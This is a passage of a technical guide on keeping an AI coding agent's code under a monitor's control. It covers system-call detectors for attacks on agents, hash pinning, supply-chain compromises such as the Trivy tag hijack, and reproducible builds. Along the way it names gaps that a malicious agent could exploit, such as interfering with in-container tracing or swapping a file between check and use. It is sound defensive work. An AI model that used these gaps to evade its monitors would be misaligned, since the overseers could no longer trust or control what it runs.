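| Llama-3.1-8B, a language model trained on the sessions | System calls only | 98.1% | 2.6% |

At a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, a company with 1,000 harmless sessions a day would still have to investigate 26 of them. When King and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 1% of harmless sessions would cause an alarm, the Llama detector caught 82.2% of the attacks. They chose that threshold using the same sessions they used to measure the result, so the detector might do worse in a real deployment.

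The detectors in the table had also been given, in training or as examples, the same kinds of attack they were tested on. In a harder test, the researchers left out one family of attacks at a time and tested the detectors on it. The score was the probability that a detector rates a random attack session higher than a random session without a successful attack, so guessing would score 0.5. Llama scored 0.922, which fell to 0.759 after the researchers hid most network addresses and temporary file names and retrained it. Some of its success probably came from addresses and names specific to the experiment, which an attacker elsewhere wouldn't use.

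Ready-made rules for system calls could not replace training. Falco, a widely used open-source tool, raised an alarm in every session, including harmless ones. Its default rules treat starting a shell or writing a hidden temporary file as suspicious, and Claude Code does both in normal use.

System calls also revealed some attacks much better than others. System calls worked very well when a tampered tool copied data into a log file, because the transcript contained no sign of it. They worked less well when an attack only changed a reference in text that the agent retrieved, because this left little trace in the kernel.

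The study doesn't solve the company's problem with tablekit, because its traces contain paths and arguments but the researchers don't list file digests among the data they collected. A detector might notice that a module behaves badly without identifying which version ran, while a digest comparison would flag an unread module that has so far done nothing wrong. The company therefore has reason to keep both traces and digests, and it should keep them outside the agent's reach. In the experiment, strace ran inside the agent's container, and the researchers acknowledge that a malicious agent could in principle interfere with it.

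### The sales report, file by file

Before running report.py on a fresh virtual machine, the company deletes all stored compiled copies and sets Python not to save new ones. An IMA rule logs every file that the agent's account executes, loads as a library or reads, and a second machine receives the log as the script runs. The log also lists data files, such as the sales figures, so the company uses Python's table of imported modules to pick out the Python files that ran as code. The script starts no other programs.

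The company then compares the digests with I and D, which now list individual files. I includes every file in the tablekit repository and the cellfmt wheel, because the monitor has read them all.

| Executed file | Digest | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Python interpreter | c582 | In D: the company built it from approved source |
| Python's standard library, 58 files | 58 digests | In I or D: approved source files and the company's builds of them |
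| report.py | 3fa1 | In I: the monitor read these bytes |
| tablekit/\_\_init\_\_.py | 0d4e | In I: identical to a file in the repository |
| tablekit/layout.py | 77b2 | In I: identical to a file in the repository |
| tablekit/\_version.py | e19c | **None: no file in the repository has this digest** |
| cellfmt/\_\_init\_\_.py | 5a08 | In I: the monitor read this file inside the wheel |
| System C library | 2f6b | Not checked: the company trusts the layers below the interpreter |

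The table omits the two wheels, b70c and 91de, because Python loaded the files inside them. For tablekit, only one of those files still needs explaining.

`_version.py` may well be harmless. Many Python projects have their build tool write the version number into a file like this, which is why it isn't in the repository. But an attacker could choose the same name. The table covers only this run. If next month's report uses tablekit's PDF export, Python may load modules that nobody has checked.

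The company saves a copy of \_version.py, labelled with its digest, before anyone updates or reinstalls tablekit, so the monitor can then read the bytes that ran.

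## Pinning inspected files by hash

The company kept a copy of \_version.py, the one tablekit file that it couldn't match to the repository. Suppose the monitor reads this copy, finds only a version number and approves it. Its digest, e19c, is then added to I, and the approvals cover every file in that run from the interpreter up. The agent will run the report again next month. To avoid repeating the investigation, the company can use *hash pinning*, which means recording the digests of approved files and refusing to use any others.

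### Reading and hashing the same bytes

The procedure has five steps:

1. Read the file once, as raw bytes.
2. Compute the SHA-256 digest of those bytes before doing anything else to them.
3. Give the monitor the same bytes. If it needs text, decode the copy in memory instead of opening the file again.
4. Store the digest and the verdict in one record, along with the date, the monitor's version and the kind of object (a whole wheel, say, or one file inside it). Keep the record where the agent can't edit it.
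5. Hash the file again at the moment of use, and refuse to run it if no approval has that digest.

In Python, the first three steps look like this, where "monitor" stands for whatever does the inspecting:

```python
data = open("report.py", "rb").read()
digest = hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest()
verdict = monitor(data)
```

If the hashing tool and the monitor each open the file separately by name, the agent could save a new version between the two reads. The record would then pair the monitor's verdict on one version with the hash of another.

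The "rb" tells Python to read raw bytes. A single extra byte gives a completely different digest:

| Content | Length | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|---|
| hello | 5 bytes | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824 |
| hello, then a newline | 6 bytes | 5891b5b522d5df086d0ff0b110fbd9d21bb4fc7163af34d08286a2e846f6be03 |

People who try this at a Linux command line often get the second digest when they expect the first, because the "echo" command adds a newline.

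### Why tidying a file before hashing is unsafe

Tidying files before hashing them can prevent alarms over trivial edits, but it can also give different files the same digest. For example, Python's ordinary text mode turns two-character Windows line endings into single newlines. A program that hashes the resulting text can't tell apart two files whose line endings differ on every line. Some programs also drop any bytes they can't decode, so an attacker could add such bytes without changing the digest.

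Differences that look trivial can change what a program does. Suppose report.py contains these lines:

```python
if customer_agreed:
    save_copy()
    send_report()
```

In Python, indentation determines which lines an `if` statement controls. If a script calls `send_report()` only when the customer has agreed, removing the spaces before that call makes the script send the report regardless. A tool that strips leading spaces before hashing gives both versions the same digest, so approving one also approves the other. Ignoring harmless differences makes more sense when someone rebuilds a package and can look at what differs.

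Signed statements raise the same problem. They often use JSON, a text format for structured data, and two JSON files can hold the same information with different spacing or in a different order. Many signing schemes therefore rewrite the data in a standard "canonical" form before signing it, and again before checking the signature. Latacora's *How (not) to sign a JSON object* (2019) describes how this went wrong in SAML, an XML-based standard that lets people log in to one service through another. An attacker could use a user name with a comment between Barney's address and ".evil.com". The canonical form dropped the comment, so the signature covered the full name ending in ".evil.com". Many programs read only the text before the comment and took the user to be Barney.

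Canonical forms also cause trouble without an attacker. Python and Go implementations of The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing software updates securely, used different versions of canonical JSON. According to *RFC on the use of Canonical JSON in TUF*, the two implementations produced incompatible files.

The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) avoids canonical forms altogether. It is the signature envelope for in-toto, a framework for signed statements about how software was made. The signer treats the message as a plain string of bytes and signs a slightly longer string, which Sigstore's *package dsse* defines as follows:

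"DSSEv1" + space + length of type + space + type + space + length of message + space + message

The type tells the recipient how to interpret the message. For a plain-text message containing "hello", the signed string would be:

`DSSEv1 10 text/plain 5 hello`

The lengths show where each part ends. Amazon's first scheme for signing requests ran names and values together without marking where each one ended. In Latacora's example, a request to create a widget called "iddqdUnsafetrue" had the same signature as a request to create one called "iddqd" with the option "Unsafe" set to true. An attacker who could choose the name could turn on the option.

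The recipient of a DSSE envelope checks the signature against the bytes that arrived and only then parses them. PyPI's attestations work this way, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Index hosted attestations* treats the signed statement as "an opaque binary blob". But DSSE can't guarantee that two programs will interpret the same bytes the same way. If a JSON file gives two values for the same field, one program may keep the first and another the last. The program that acts on a statement should therefore use the same parser as the program that checked it.

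### Choosing what to hash

For a package, the company can hash the archive or the files inside it. The archive's digest is convenient because installers can check it. If the company lists the tablekit wheel with its digest, pip, Python's standard installer, will refuse any other file. In this mode pip also requires a digest for every indirect dependency, so it won't install cellfmt unless the company lists that package's digest too. But an execution log will contain the digests of the files inside the wheel, not the digest of the wheel itself.

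Wheels already have a list of those files, called RECORD, which usually gives a checksum for each. The packaging standard requires installers to reject a wheel whose files don't match RECORD, but most skip this check, according to PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025). RECORD is inside the wheel, so anyone who alters the wheel can alter the list too. The company should trust RECORD only after checking the wheel's own digest.

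Pinning a folder requires a manifest, which is a sorted list of every file's path, permissions and digest. The manifest's digest identifies the whole folder. Hashing the files' concatenated contents instead would repeat Amazon's mistake, because someone could move the last line of one file to the start of the next without changing the digest. The manifest also reveals added files. If the agent saves cellfmt.py next to report.py, all the pinned files still match their digests, but a new manifest of the folder has an extra line.

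Permissions belong in the manifest because a file's digest covers only its contents. According to an audit report published by in-toto (2023), the framework did not verify metadata such as permissions, which could cause security problems unless people first packed the files into a container format.

| What the company hashes | Harmless changes that break the pin | What the digest doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
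| The archive as downloaded | Different compression, new dates, a different file order | How a program will unpack it |
| The archive after decompression | New dates, a different file order | The compressed file that arrived |
| Each file separately | Converted line endings, edited comments | Names, permissions and extra files |
| A manifest of the folder | Converted line endings, edited comments, renamed files | Anything the manifest leaves out |

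Line endings can break a pin even if nobody edits the file. Git, which most projects use to store source code, can convert line endings when it copies files to a Windows computer. The same commit then produces one digest for report.py on Linux and another on Windows. The company should turn off this conversion, which takes one line in a Git settings file, and keep hashing the raw file.

Compression caused a much larger disruption in 2023. GitHub lets people download any revision of a project as a compressed archive, which it creates on request and later deletes. On 30 January it installed a new version of Git that compressed these archives slightly differently. *Update on the future stability of source code archives and hashes* (GitHub, 2023) explains that the files inside were identical but the archives had new digests. *How GitHub's upgrade broke Bazel builds* (Conrod, 2023) reports that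 the change broke a huge number of projects that used the build tool Bazel, because they had pinned the archives by digest.

GitHub reversed the change. It promised to keep the archives stable for at least a year and to give six months' notice of any later change, except in a security emergency. It advised people who only need the same source files to request them by commit ID, which fixes the files but not the compressed archive around them. For people who need an unchanging archive for security, it recommended the files that maintainers attach to a release. But those were the files that the attacker replaced at OVHcloud, so these attached files still need a digest recorded elsewhere.

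It is safer to hash an archive exactly as it arrived than to avoid the compression problem by decompressing it first and hashing the result. Decompressing first would make the company's software process an unknown file before checking it. A small malicious archive can expand until it fills the disk, and Alpha-Omega (2025) reports that Python and its packaging tools have had several vulnerabilities in handling ZIP and tar archives since 2024. If the company keeps a copy of the original archive, it won't matter if GitHub later produces a different one. The company can also store the digests of the files inside, so that if the archive's digest changes, it can check whether any of the files changed too.

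### Names that move

A pin works only if it names the content directly. Git tags such as "v2.1" don't, because anyone with enough access to a repository can move a tag to another commit. A commit ID is a hash of the files, the message, the dates and the IDs of earlier commits, so changing a file changes the ID. Most repositories still compute this hash with SHA-1, an older function. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Git now detects that attack, but a company that wants more assurance can also store a manifest of the files' SHA-256 hashes.

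The Trivy break-in of March 2026 shows the difference between tags and commit IDs. Many projects run Trivy through GitHub Actions, which automates builds and tests. Their instructions name a ready-made step, trivy-action, and usually a version tag. In late February, attackers stole an access token from Trivy's own automated builds. The maintainers noticed and replaced their credentials, but not all at once, and the attackers kept their access.

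At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers redirected 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags to malicious commits. They did the same to all seven tags of setup-trivy, a related step that installs the scanner. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) puts the exposure at about 12 hours for trivy-action and four for setup-trivy. Any project that used one of these tags during that time ran the malicious code, even though the project's own instructions had not changed.

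The malicious code collected passwords, keys and other secrets, then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, describes how the attackers disguised their commits by copying the author, dates and message of the commit that each tag had pointed to before. Some of the commits were dated 2021 or 2022 but followed a commit from March 2026, and they lacked the signatures that GitHub had put on the originals, but hardly anyone checks such details for a version they have used for years.

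The attackers later used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of other projects' packages, including LiteLLM and the phone and messaging toolkit Telnyx (Akamai, 2026).

Projects were unaffected if they had pinned trivy-action to a recent safe commit or used 0.35.0, the one tag the attackers left unchanged. GitHub's advisory says that tag was protected by the immutable-release setting, which OVHcloud had left off. Aqua also mentions the setting, but says the tag already pointed to the commit on which the attackers based their changes, so they had a reason to leave it alone. It adds that GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside every malicious tag, possibly because the attackers had locked the releases after changing them. Such a badge shows that a release can't change from now on, but its content may already be malicious.

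A package version can also change after its release. Until recently, PyPI let maintainers add new files to a release of any age. A thief with a maintainer's credentials could have added a malicious wheel to a years-old version of tablekit, and pip might have preferred it to the file the monitor had read. PyPI now rejects new files once a release is 14 days old. Larson, writing on PyPI's blog, knows of no case of anyone abusing the old rule. A company that lists digests as well as version numbers doesn't depend on the new limit.

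### Closing the check-to-use gap

Hashing report.py at launch still leaves a short gap between check and use, because Python opens the file again after the comparison. For a single script, the launcher can close the gap by passing Python the bytes it just hashed. A program with hundreds of files needs a different method.

The simplest solution is to run a copy that the agent can't change. The company puts the approved files in a separate read-only folder owned by another account. Once the copy is complete, the company hashes it, in case the originals changed during copying. The agent can still edit its own report.py, but the monthly job runs the version in the protected folder. An administrator can undo these protections, so the agent must not have administrator rights.

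Linux can also protect individual files with fs-verity. Once it is enabled for a file, the kernel makes the contents permanently read-only and divides them into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes. It hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes, and so on, building a tree with a single hash at the top. Whenever a program reads a block, the kernel checks it against the tree and returns an error if it doesn't match. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so one block can hold 128 of them, and a one-gigabyte file needs only three levels of hashes. The kernel can therefore check a large file as the program reads it, without hashing the whole file at launch.

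However, fs-verity doesn't prevent the agent from deleting the file and replacing it, so something still has to compare the file's fs-verity digest with the approved list. IMA, which the company used earlier to log digests, can do this in its appraisal mode. The kernel looks up a reference value stored with each file and blocks access if the file doesn't match.

The reference value can be a plain hash or a signature. A plain hash is a poor choice here because the kernel updates it when a program edits the file normally, so the agent could rewrite report.py and the new version would still pass. The company should sign the approved digests with a key kept on another machine and have IMA accept only signed files. As with logging, the rules must cover the files Python reads as well as the programs the kernel starts.

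For containers, the company can make the check when a server receives a request to start an image. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, can reject requests that break a company's rules, such as a rule requiring a digest instead of a tag. This would have helped on 22 March, when the Trivy attackers uploaded malicious images to Docker Hub, a public registry for container images. Anyone who asked for "latest" over roughly the next ten hours may have received a malicious image. People who referred to images by digest were not affected, according to GitHub's advisory.

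A rule that accepts any digest would also accept the digest of a malicious image, so the server has to compare each digest with the list of images that the monitor approved. The monitor also needs to record which image it read, because one tag often covers several images. The advisory lists separate digests for Trivy 0.69.4 builds for different processors, and a scan of the Intel image doesn't cover the ARM one.

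### What a pin doesn't settle

A pin fixes which file runs, but that file may be unsafe, so the digest has to come from the bytes that the monitor read. A developer who followed the usual advice on the evening of 19 March, and replaced the trivy-action tag with the commit ID it pointed to, would have pinned the malicious commit. To build their malicious version of the scanner, the Trivy attackers changed the reference for a standard GitHub step to the ID of a commit they had made. A reviewer who checked only that every reference had a full commit ID would have let that change through.

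A pinned file may download other files that nobody has pinned. Before 9 April 2025, trivy-action referred to setup-trivy without pinning its commit. Projects that had pinned an older commit of trivy-action ran a safe version of it, which then downloaded the malicious setup-trivy. The monitor should look for downloads in the files it approves, and the company can cut off network access while the program runs. When pip builds a package from source, it may also download build tools that the list of digests doesn't cover, so the company should accept only prebuilt wheels.

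Automatic updates can weaken pins in a way that is harder to notice. Many teams use a tool that checks for new releases and proposes updating the project's dependency list with the new version number and digest. Some teams accept the change automatically once the tests pass. The list still has a digest for every package, but the newest digests only identify the files the registry supplied at the time of the update. The company can prevent this by keeping the monitor's approved digests in a separate list and accepting an update only when its digest is in both lists.

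Waiting a week before adopting new releases would also help, since the malicious Trivy 0.69.4 was available for only about three hours. The wait wouldn't have protected users of the redirected tags, because those tags had old version numbers.

Finally, two programs may unpack the same archive differently. A wheel is a ZIP file, which describes its contents both beside each file and in a central directory at the end, and the two descriptions can disagree. In 2025 researchers found that uv, a popular installer, didn't always extract the same files as installers that use Python's own ZIP code. A monitor could have unpacked a wheel with one program and found harmless files, while the installer extracted different files from the same wheel, even though the digest matched both times.

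PyPI now rejects wheels in which the archive's two descriptions of its contents disagree, a file name appears twice, or extra data follows the end of the archive. It also announced that from February 2026 it would refuse new wheels whose contents don't match RECORD. Only eight of the 13,468 projects with wheels among PyPI's 15,000 most downloaded had either kind of problem. PyPI found no evidence that anyone had exploited such mismatches there, but Astral, which makes uv, urges people who install packages from other registries to check those as well.

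The company can avoid depending on a registry's checks by unpacking each wheel once. The monitor reads the unpacked files, the company pins their manifest, and the server runs a protected copy of the same folder, so no other program has to open the archive.

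## Rebuilding an artifact from source and comparing

A pin protects the company when the monitor has read the exact file that will run. For a lot of software, that file is too hard to read usefully. The company's Python interpreter is compiled machine code, and many npm packages contain JavaScript that a build tool has minified into a few very long lines. The monitor reads the source instead, and the machine runs a file built from it. The two have different digests even when nobody has tampered with either, so comparing digests can't show whether the file was built from that source.

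The company can still link the published file to its source by rebuilding the source and comparing the result with that file. If the two match, the company adds the published file's digest to D, which holds the digests of files shown to derive from approved source.

### Rebuilding the tablekit wheel

The monitor has read every file in tablekit's repository, but the company has only matched the few modules that last month's report loaded. A rebuild could cover the whole wheel, b70c, including the PDF export that next month's report may use. It takes five steps:

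1. **Recover the commit.** The company needs the exact revision that the maintainers built. A tag such as "v2.1" is a good place to start, though someone may have moved it since the release.
2. **Recover the tools, dependencies and commands.** A file called pyproject.toml in the repository gives the build tool, often without an exact version. The published wheel may fill the gap, because its WHEEL file usually has a line such as "Generator: setuptools (75.6.0)".
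3. **Rebuild in isolation.** Building runs the project's own scripts, so the company uses a new container with no passwords or keys in it. It installs the build tools by digest, then cuts off the network.
4. **Compare.** If the digests match, the work is finished. If they don't, the company compares the contents.
5. **Explain each difference.** The company guesses a cause, changes that one thing and builds again to see whether the difference disappears.

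The third step might look like this:

```
git checkout <full commit ID>
export SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=$(git log -1 --format=%ct)
python -m build --wheel --no-isolation
sha256sum dist/*.whl
```

The second line sets a fixed date, here the date of the commit, for build tools to write into files instead of the current time. The `--no-isolation` option makes Python use the build tools already in the container instead of downloading new ones.

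Suppose the result isn't b70c. The company runs diffoscope, which Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that develops it, calls an "in-depth and content-aware diff utility". It opens both wheels and shows that three files differ, and how. `_version.py` has a placeholder instead of the version number, because the build tool gets the number from the Git history and the company copied the source without it. WHEEL shows a newer release of setuptools. RECORD differs only because it lists the digests of the other two files.

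The company restores the Git history, installs setuptools 75.6.0 and rebuilds the wheel. The digest is now b70c, so both explanations were right. The wheel can go into D if the company has approved that release of setuptools or decided to trust it.

### Reproducible and verifiable builds

A build is *reproducible* if the same source, environment and instructions always produce the same artifact, byte for byte. An artifact is *verifiable* if an outsider who starts with only the published file can recover enough information to rebuild an equivalent copy. Solarin and colleagues separate the two because a project can easily have reproducible builds without verifiable artifacts. For example, Tablekit's maintainers may get the same wheel every time they build on their own laptop, but if they never published the commit or the version of setuptools, nobody else can repeat the build.

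The Generator line helped the company, but it covers only one tool. Cannon (2026) writes in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that PyPI has no defined way to perform reproducible builds. He thinks it could have one without extra work for package uploaders. A record of the build software would be useful even if nobody rebuilt anything, because people could search it after learning that attackers had compromised a tool.

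### How often independent rebuilds match

Solarin and colleagues measured verifiability for 34,005 packages from Crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems, using the newest release of each as of May 2026. Their program had to work without human help and use only what the registry provides or links to. To find the commit a package was built from, it looked for provenance records, then for source information inside the package, then for a matching tag. If these failed, it searched for the version number in commits from seven days before the upload to two days after it. If that failed too, it took the latest commit before the upload.

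The program then built each package with the registry's standard commands and compared the result with the published file at three levels. The researchers defined a fourth level, but didn't use it because nobody can reliably test it for arbitrary packages.

| Level | What must match | Example of a difference it allows |
|---|---|---|
| L1: identical bytes | The whole published file | None |
| L2: identical contents | Every file inside the archive | New dates or different compression |
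| L3: identical code | Every file inside, apart from a fixed list of metadata | Another version of setuptools in WHEEL |
| L4: identical behaviour | What the program does | Code written differently with the same effect |

These are the results for packages without attestations. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Registry | Packages that reached a comparison | Comparisons that matched at L1, L2 or L3 | Matches among all packages tried |
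|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |

Finding the right commit was the most common obstacle. Crates.io did best partly because its packages usually contain the commit ID. Packages with attestations did better in every registry, though mostly because of how the projects that adopt attestations work. The figures could be too low, since the program failed to rebuild any project that needed unusual commands. They could also be too high for the registries as a whole, because the researchers left out packages without a link to a public repository, which made up 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry.

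Randomness in the build was a minor problem. The researchers built everything twice, and between 93% and 100% of the pairs were identical, depending on the registry. Most mismatches arose because the researchers' setup differed from the maintainers'. To find the differences, the researchers studied packages that had not reached L1. Two researchers examined 48 packages by hand, and an AI coding agent then examined another 134. The agent had to test each suspected cause by correcting it and rebuilding.

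They identified 185 causes in those 134 packages. The most common, with 47 cases, was a different version of a build tool or dependency. For example, the maintainers of tidesurf 0.2.1 had used version 3.2.3 of Cython, which translates Python into C. The rebuild used version 3.2.6, which produced different C files. In 38 cases the project's automated release process had changed the source before building it, and in 28 it had generated extra files. These three groups account for 61% of the causes. All 134 packages had provenance records, so the mix may differ for packages without them.

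Rerunning the project's own release process rarely recovered these missing steps. The researchers tried it on 105 packages from Crates.io and 105 from npm. It improved the result for one Crates.io package and four npm packages, and only one mismatch became an exact match. Even packages that were trivial to rebuild the ordinary way failed about nine times out of ten with this method.

A package's size and popularity made little difference to whether it matched, but its build method mattered much more. Python packages built with the tool hatchling often matched at L1 or L2, while those using the old setup.py method rarely matched at all. Packages with compiled parts also did badly because the compiled output depends on the exact compiler and its settings.

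A mismatch can also come from a mistake in the rebuild. In *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds*, Dietrich and Hassanshahi (2026) studied 28 popular Java packages, chosen from a much larger collection because their source code differed between the maintainers' releases and rebuilds by Google or Oracle. These cases are therefore exceptional. Most of the differences were in code that the build had generated. For instance, the networking library netty includes its own commit ID, shortened to seven characters in the maintainers' copy and ten in Google's.

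Other differences mattered more. Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large amounts of data, uses its own renamed copy of a Google library, but Google's rebuild used the original, which can lead to subtle differences in behaviour. The researchers ran the same build of ST4, a text-template library, ten times and found that the order of checks in the generated code varied. Three packages had apparently been built from different commits, and for two of these the rebuilders had relied on a release tag that didn't match the published code.

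### How much a mismatch tells the company

Suppose the company rebuilds 1,000 npm packages without attestations and gets the same rates as Solarin and colleagues:

- 1,000 × 50.9% = 509 packages reach a comparison
- 509 × 52.9% ≈ 269 match
- 509 − 269 = 240 don't match

The remaining 491 packages never reach a comparison. Suppose an attacker has tampered with exactly one package, that it's among the 509, and that the tampering causes a mismatch. A mismatch then raises a package's chance of being the bad one from 1 in 509 to 1 in 240, which is still far too low to accuse anyone. If the attacker tampered with one of the other 491 instead, the company learns nothing about it from the comparison.

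Solarin and colleagues needed 30 to 60 minutes to explain each package's mismatch by hand. At that speed, investigating all 240 mismatched packages would take one person 120 to 240 hours, or three to six working weeks. It could easily take the company longer, because the researchers could consult a record of each package's release process, which the company may not have.

The 269 matches are more useful because the company can set those packages aside, unless the attacker hid the change in something the comparison ignores or also compromised the rebuild.

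A mismatch is stronger evidence of a problem when harmless mismatches are rare. If tablekit's last twenty releases all matched and the newest one doesn't, the company should look at it the same day. To make that comparison, it should keep the results of old rebuilds. It can also save time by sorting mismatches by what changed, so that someone reads a new module before a new version number in the WHEEL file.

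### Accepting harmless differences

Dietrich and White tested how many of these false alarms a program can remove safely. They rebuilt 10,449 releases of popular Python packages, all without compiled parts, with Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild. The experiment took about 24 days on one computer.

| | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases tried | 10,449 | 10,449 |
| Rebuilt | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
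| Identical bytes | 1,092 (15.4% of rebuilds) | 1,131 (19.1% of rebuilds) |
| Source shown to be the same | 5,960 (83.9% of rebuilds) | 5,541 (93.8% of rebuilds) |
| Equivalent under the researchers' rules | 3,588 (60.2% of those with the same source) | 4,374 (78.9% of those with the same source) |

The percentages in the last row have smaller denominators than those for identical bytes, so comparing them directly exaggerates the gain. Of all 10,449 releases, about 10% or 11% have identical wheels with either tool, while 34% have equivalent wheels with Macaron and 42% with OSS Rebuild, which is still three to four times as many.

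Some rebuilds failed for trivial reasons. OSS Rebuild rejected 343 releases because of how it spelled the package name. For example, it looked for a folder beginning with "Pygments" when the wheel had "pygments". Other rebuilds succeeded but used the wrong source. Macaron built version 1.5.1 of freezegun, a testing tool, when asked for version 1.5.2. The package's provenance pointed to the commit that started the release process, but the project updated its version number in a later commit. Oracle has since fixed this in Macaron.

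To compare the wheels, the researchers wrote a program called daleq4py. It turns each wheel into a table of facts, such as the digest of a module or the name of the build tool, and applies rules that remove or standardise some of them. If the two tables then match, it treats the wheels as equivalent. It also records which rules produced each fact, so an engineer can retrace the decision.

The rules ignore the build tool's name and version if the tool is on a trusted list. They also ignore RECORD, the package's list of file digests, because the program has already computed the digests itself. They accept licence files in either the old or the new standard folder. For Python code, the program parses each file and ignores comments and formatting. Parsing preserves indentation, which tools that simply strip spaces can lose.

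### What tolerance costs

An attacker could put something harmful in any difference that a comparison ignores. Dietrich and White designed their rules to remove only information that doesn't affect behaviour, but they checked this by careful reading, without a machine-checked proof. Solarin and colleagues treat an L3 match as evidence that a package corresponds to its source, but don't claim that every ignored difference is harmless.

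The L3 list includes generated `_version.py` files like tablekit's, which Python runs when a program imports them. If the comparison skipped the whole file, an attacker could put any code in it and still get a match. A safer rule would accept a difference in such a file only if both copies do nothing except set a version number.

METADATA, which is also on the list, isn't executable, but pip uses it to determine which other packages to install. An attacker could add one line to it to bring in a malicious package without changing any of tablekit's code. To catch this, Daleq4py standardises the spelling of the listed dependencies and then compares them.

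Even comments aren't completely safe to ignore. Python skips them, but a program can open its own source file and run text it finds in a comment. An attacker could put a harmless-looking loader in the repository and add the comment with the malicious text only in the published wheel. The xz attackers similarly split their back door between test files and a build script.

The company can limit the risk by storing the match level beside each digest in D. It might accept L3 for a tool that draws charts and require L1 for anything that handles passwords. It should also keep the details excluded from the comparison. The name of the build tool doesn't affect whether two wheels do the same thing, but the company will want it if that tool later turns out to be compromised.

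### Debian and Nix

Rebuilding works much better when one organisation runs the builds, as Debian does. Debian records each build environment in a .buildinfo file, so nobody has to guess which compiler or libraries the original build used.

Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* (May 2026) that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the next release if an independent server can't reproduce it. It also blocks updates to existing packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Gevers later added that maintainers can ask for exceptions.

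Debian has two tests, which measure different things. One is a stress test that checks whether a package still comes out the same when built under different conditions. In the June results from Reproducible Builds, 95.4% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in the next release passed, 3.3% came out different and 0.9% failed to build. A month earlier, OpenNET's *В Debian утверждена обязательная поддержка воспроизводимых сборок пакетов* gave a pass rate of 75.7% for the same type of computer. That rate was lower mostly because 21% of packages had failed to compile, while only 3% had come out different.

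The other test uses the .buildinfo files to repeat the original build as closely as possible. Gevers says some people call this the "easy" test, but it checks what users care about, which is whether anyone can reproduce the files they install. *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026) gives a reproduction rate of 98.29% for packages in the next release that are the same on every type of processor. At that rate, the company would have to investigate about 17 of every 1,000 packages. Of the 1,000 npm packages, 731 had no match, even though that comparison didn't require files to be identical byte for byte.

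With so few failures, people can start refusing packages that nobody has reproduced. Reproducible Builds describes a demonstration of repro-threshold, which intercepts each Debian download and asks two independent rebuilders for a signed confirmation. The installation goes ahead only if every dependency passes too. At a reproducibility rate of 98.29%, an installation that needed 50 packages would succeed only about 42% of the time if failures were spread at random. In practice they aren't, and one Debian container image is already fully reproducible.

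These rates cover only the step from Debian's source package to the binary package. A rebuild wouldn't have exposed the xz back door, because it was already in the source package.

Nix, another package system, uses build recipes that specify the source, tools and dependencies exactly, so someone can recreate the same environment years later. The results can still differ. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, a 2025 study by Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, covers more than 709,000 package builds. The share that were identical ranged from 69% to 91% between 2017 and 2023, and build dates inside the files caused about 15% of the failures. A later report by the same researchers puts the identical share at up to 93% for 2024.

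Malka and Engelen (2026) explain in *Lila* that Nix names each build result with a hash computed from its build recipe, not its contents, so a tampered result can have exactly the same name as an untampered one. Their system, also called Lila, hashes the contents after each build, signs that hash and sends it to a server, where people can compare reports from different builders. It had collected more than 150,000 reports when they wrote the paper.

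A company can do the same on a small scale for its own software. DevGuard, a software security project, builds its container images with Nix on GitHub and again on a separate GitLab system, then compares the digests. An attacker who controls only one of the two systems can't change an image without causing a mismatch.

### When the compiler is compromised

Independent machines don't help if they all use the same compromised compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in a 1984 lecture how an attacker could hide a back door this way:

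1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it recognises the login program and adds a back door whenever it compiles it.
2. The attacker makes another change, so that the compiler also recognises its own source and adds both changes whenever it compiles itself.
3. The attacker compiles this source, installs the resulting compiler and removes both changes from the source.

The source of the login program and the compiler is now clean, and a monitor that reads every line of both will approve them. But when anyone compiles the compiler again, the installed compiler puts both changes back into the new binary. A rebuild with that compiler gives the same bytes as the original, so the comparison succeeds even though the back door is still there.

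Wheeler's reply is *diverse double-compiling*, which brings in a second, unrelated compiler. He sets it out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010). Call the suspect compiler A and the compiler that originally built it P, for parent. The tester needs the source of both, as well as a trusted compiler, T. The test has three steps:

1. Compile P's source with T. Call the result P′.
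2. Compile A's source with P′. Call the result A′.
3. Compare A′ with A, byte for byte.

P′ and the original P will probably contain different machine code, because different compilers produced them. But they have the same source, so they should produce the same output when they compile A. A′ and A are therefore identical if nobody tampered with the original build. If A contains Thompson's hidden changes, A′ lacks them and the comparison fails. When a compiler has compiled itself, A and P have the same source, and the tester uses that source in both steps.

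Wheeler gives a formal proof and tests the method on four compilers. One is GCC, a large compiler that many Linux systems use. Another is a small Lisp compiler that he had deliberately corrupted, and the test detected the corruption.

T can be slow and can even contain some other attack, as long as nothing in it affects the compilation of P or A. An attacker would have to compromise both compilers in compatible ways, which is harder if different people wrote them. The compilers have to produce the same output from the same input every time, or A′ may differ from A even without an attack. The tester must trust the computer that runs the test, including its operating system and the program that compares the files. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read that source.

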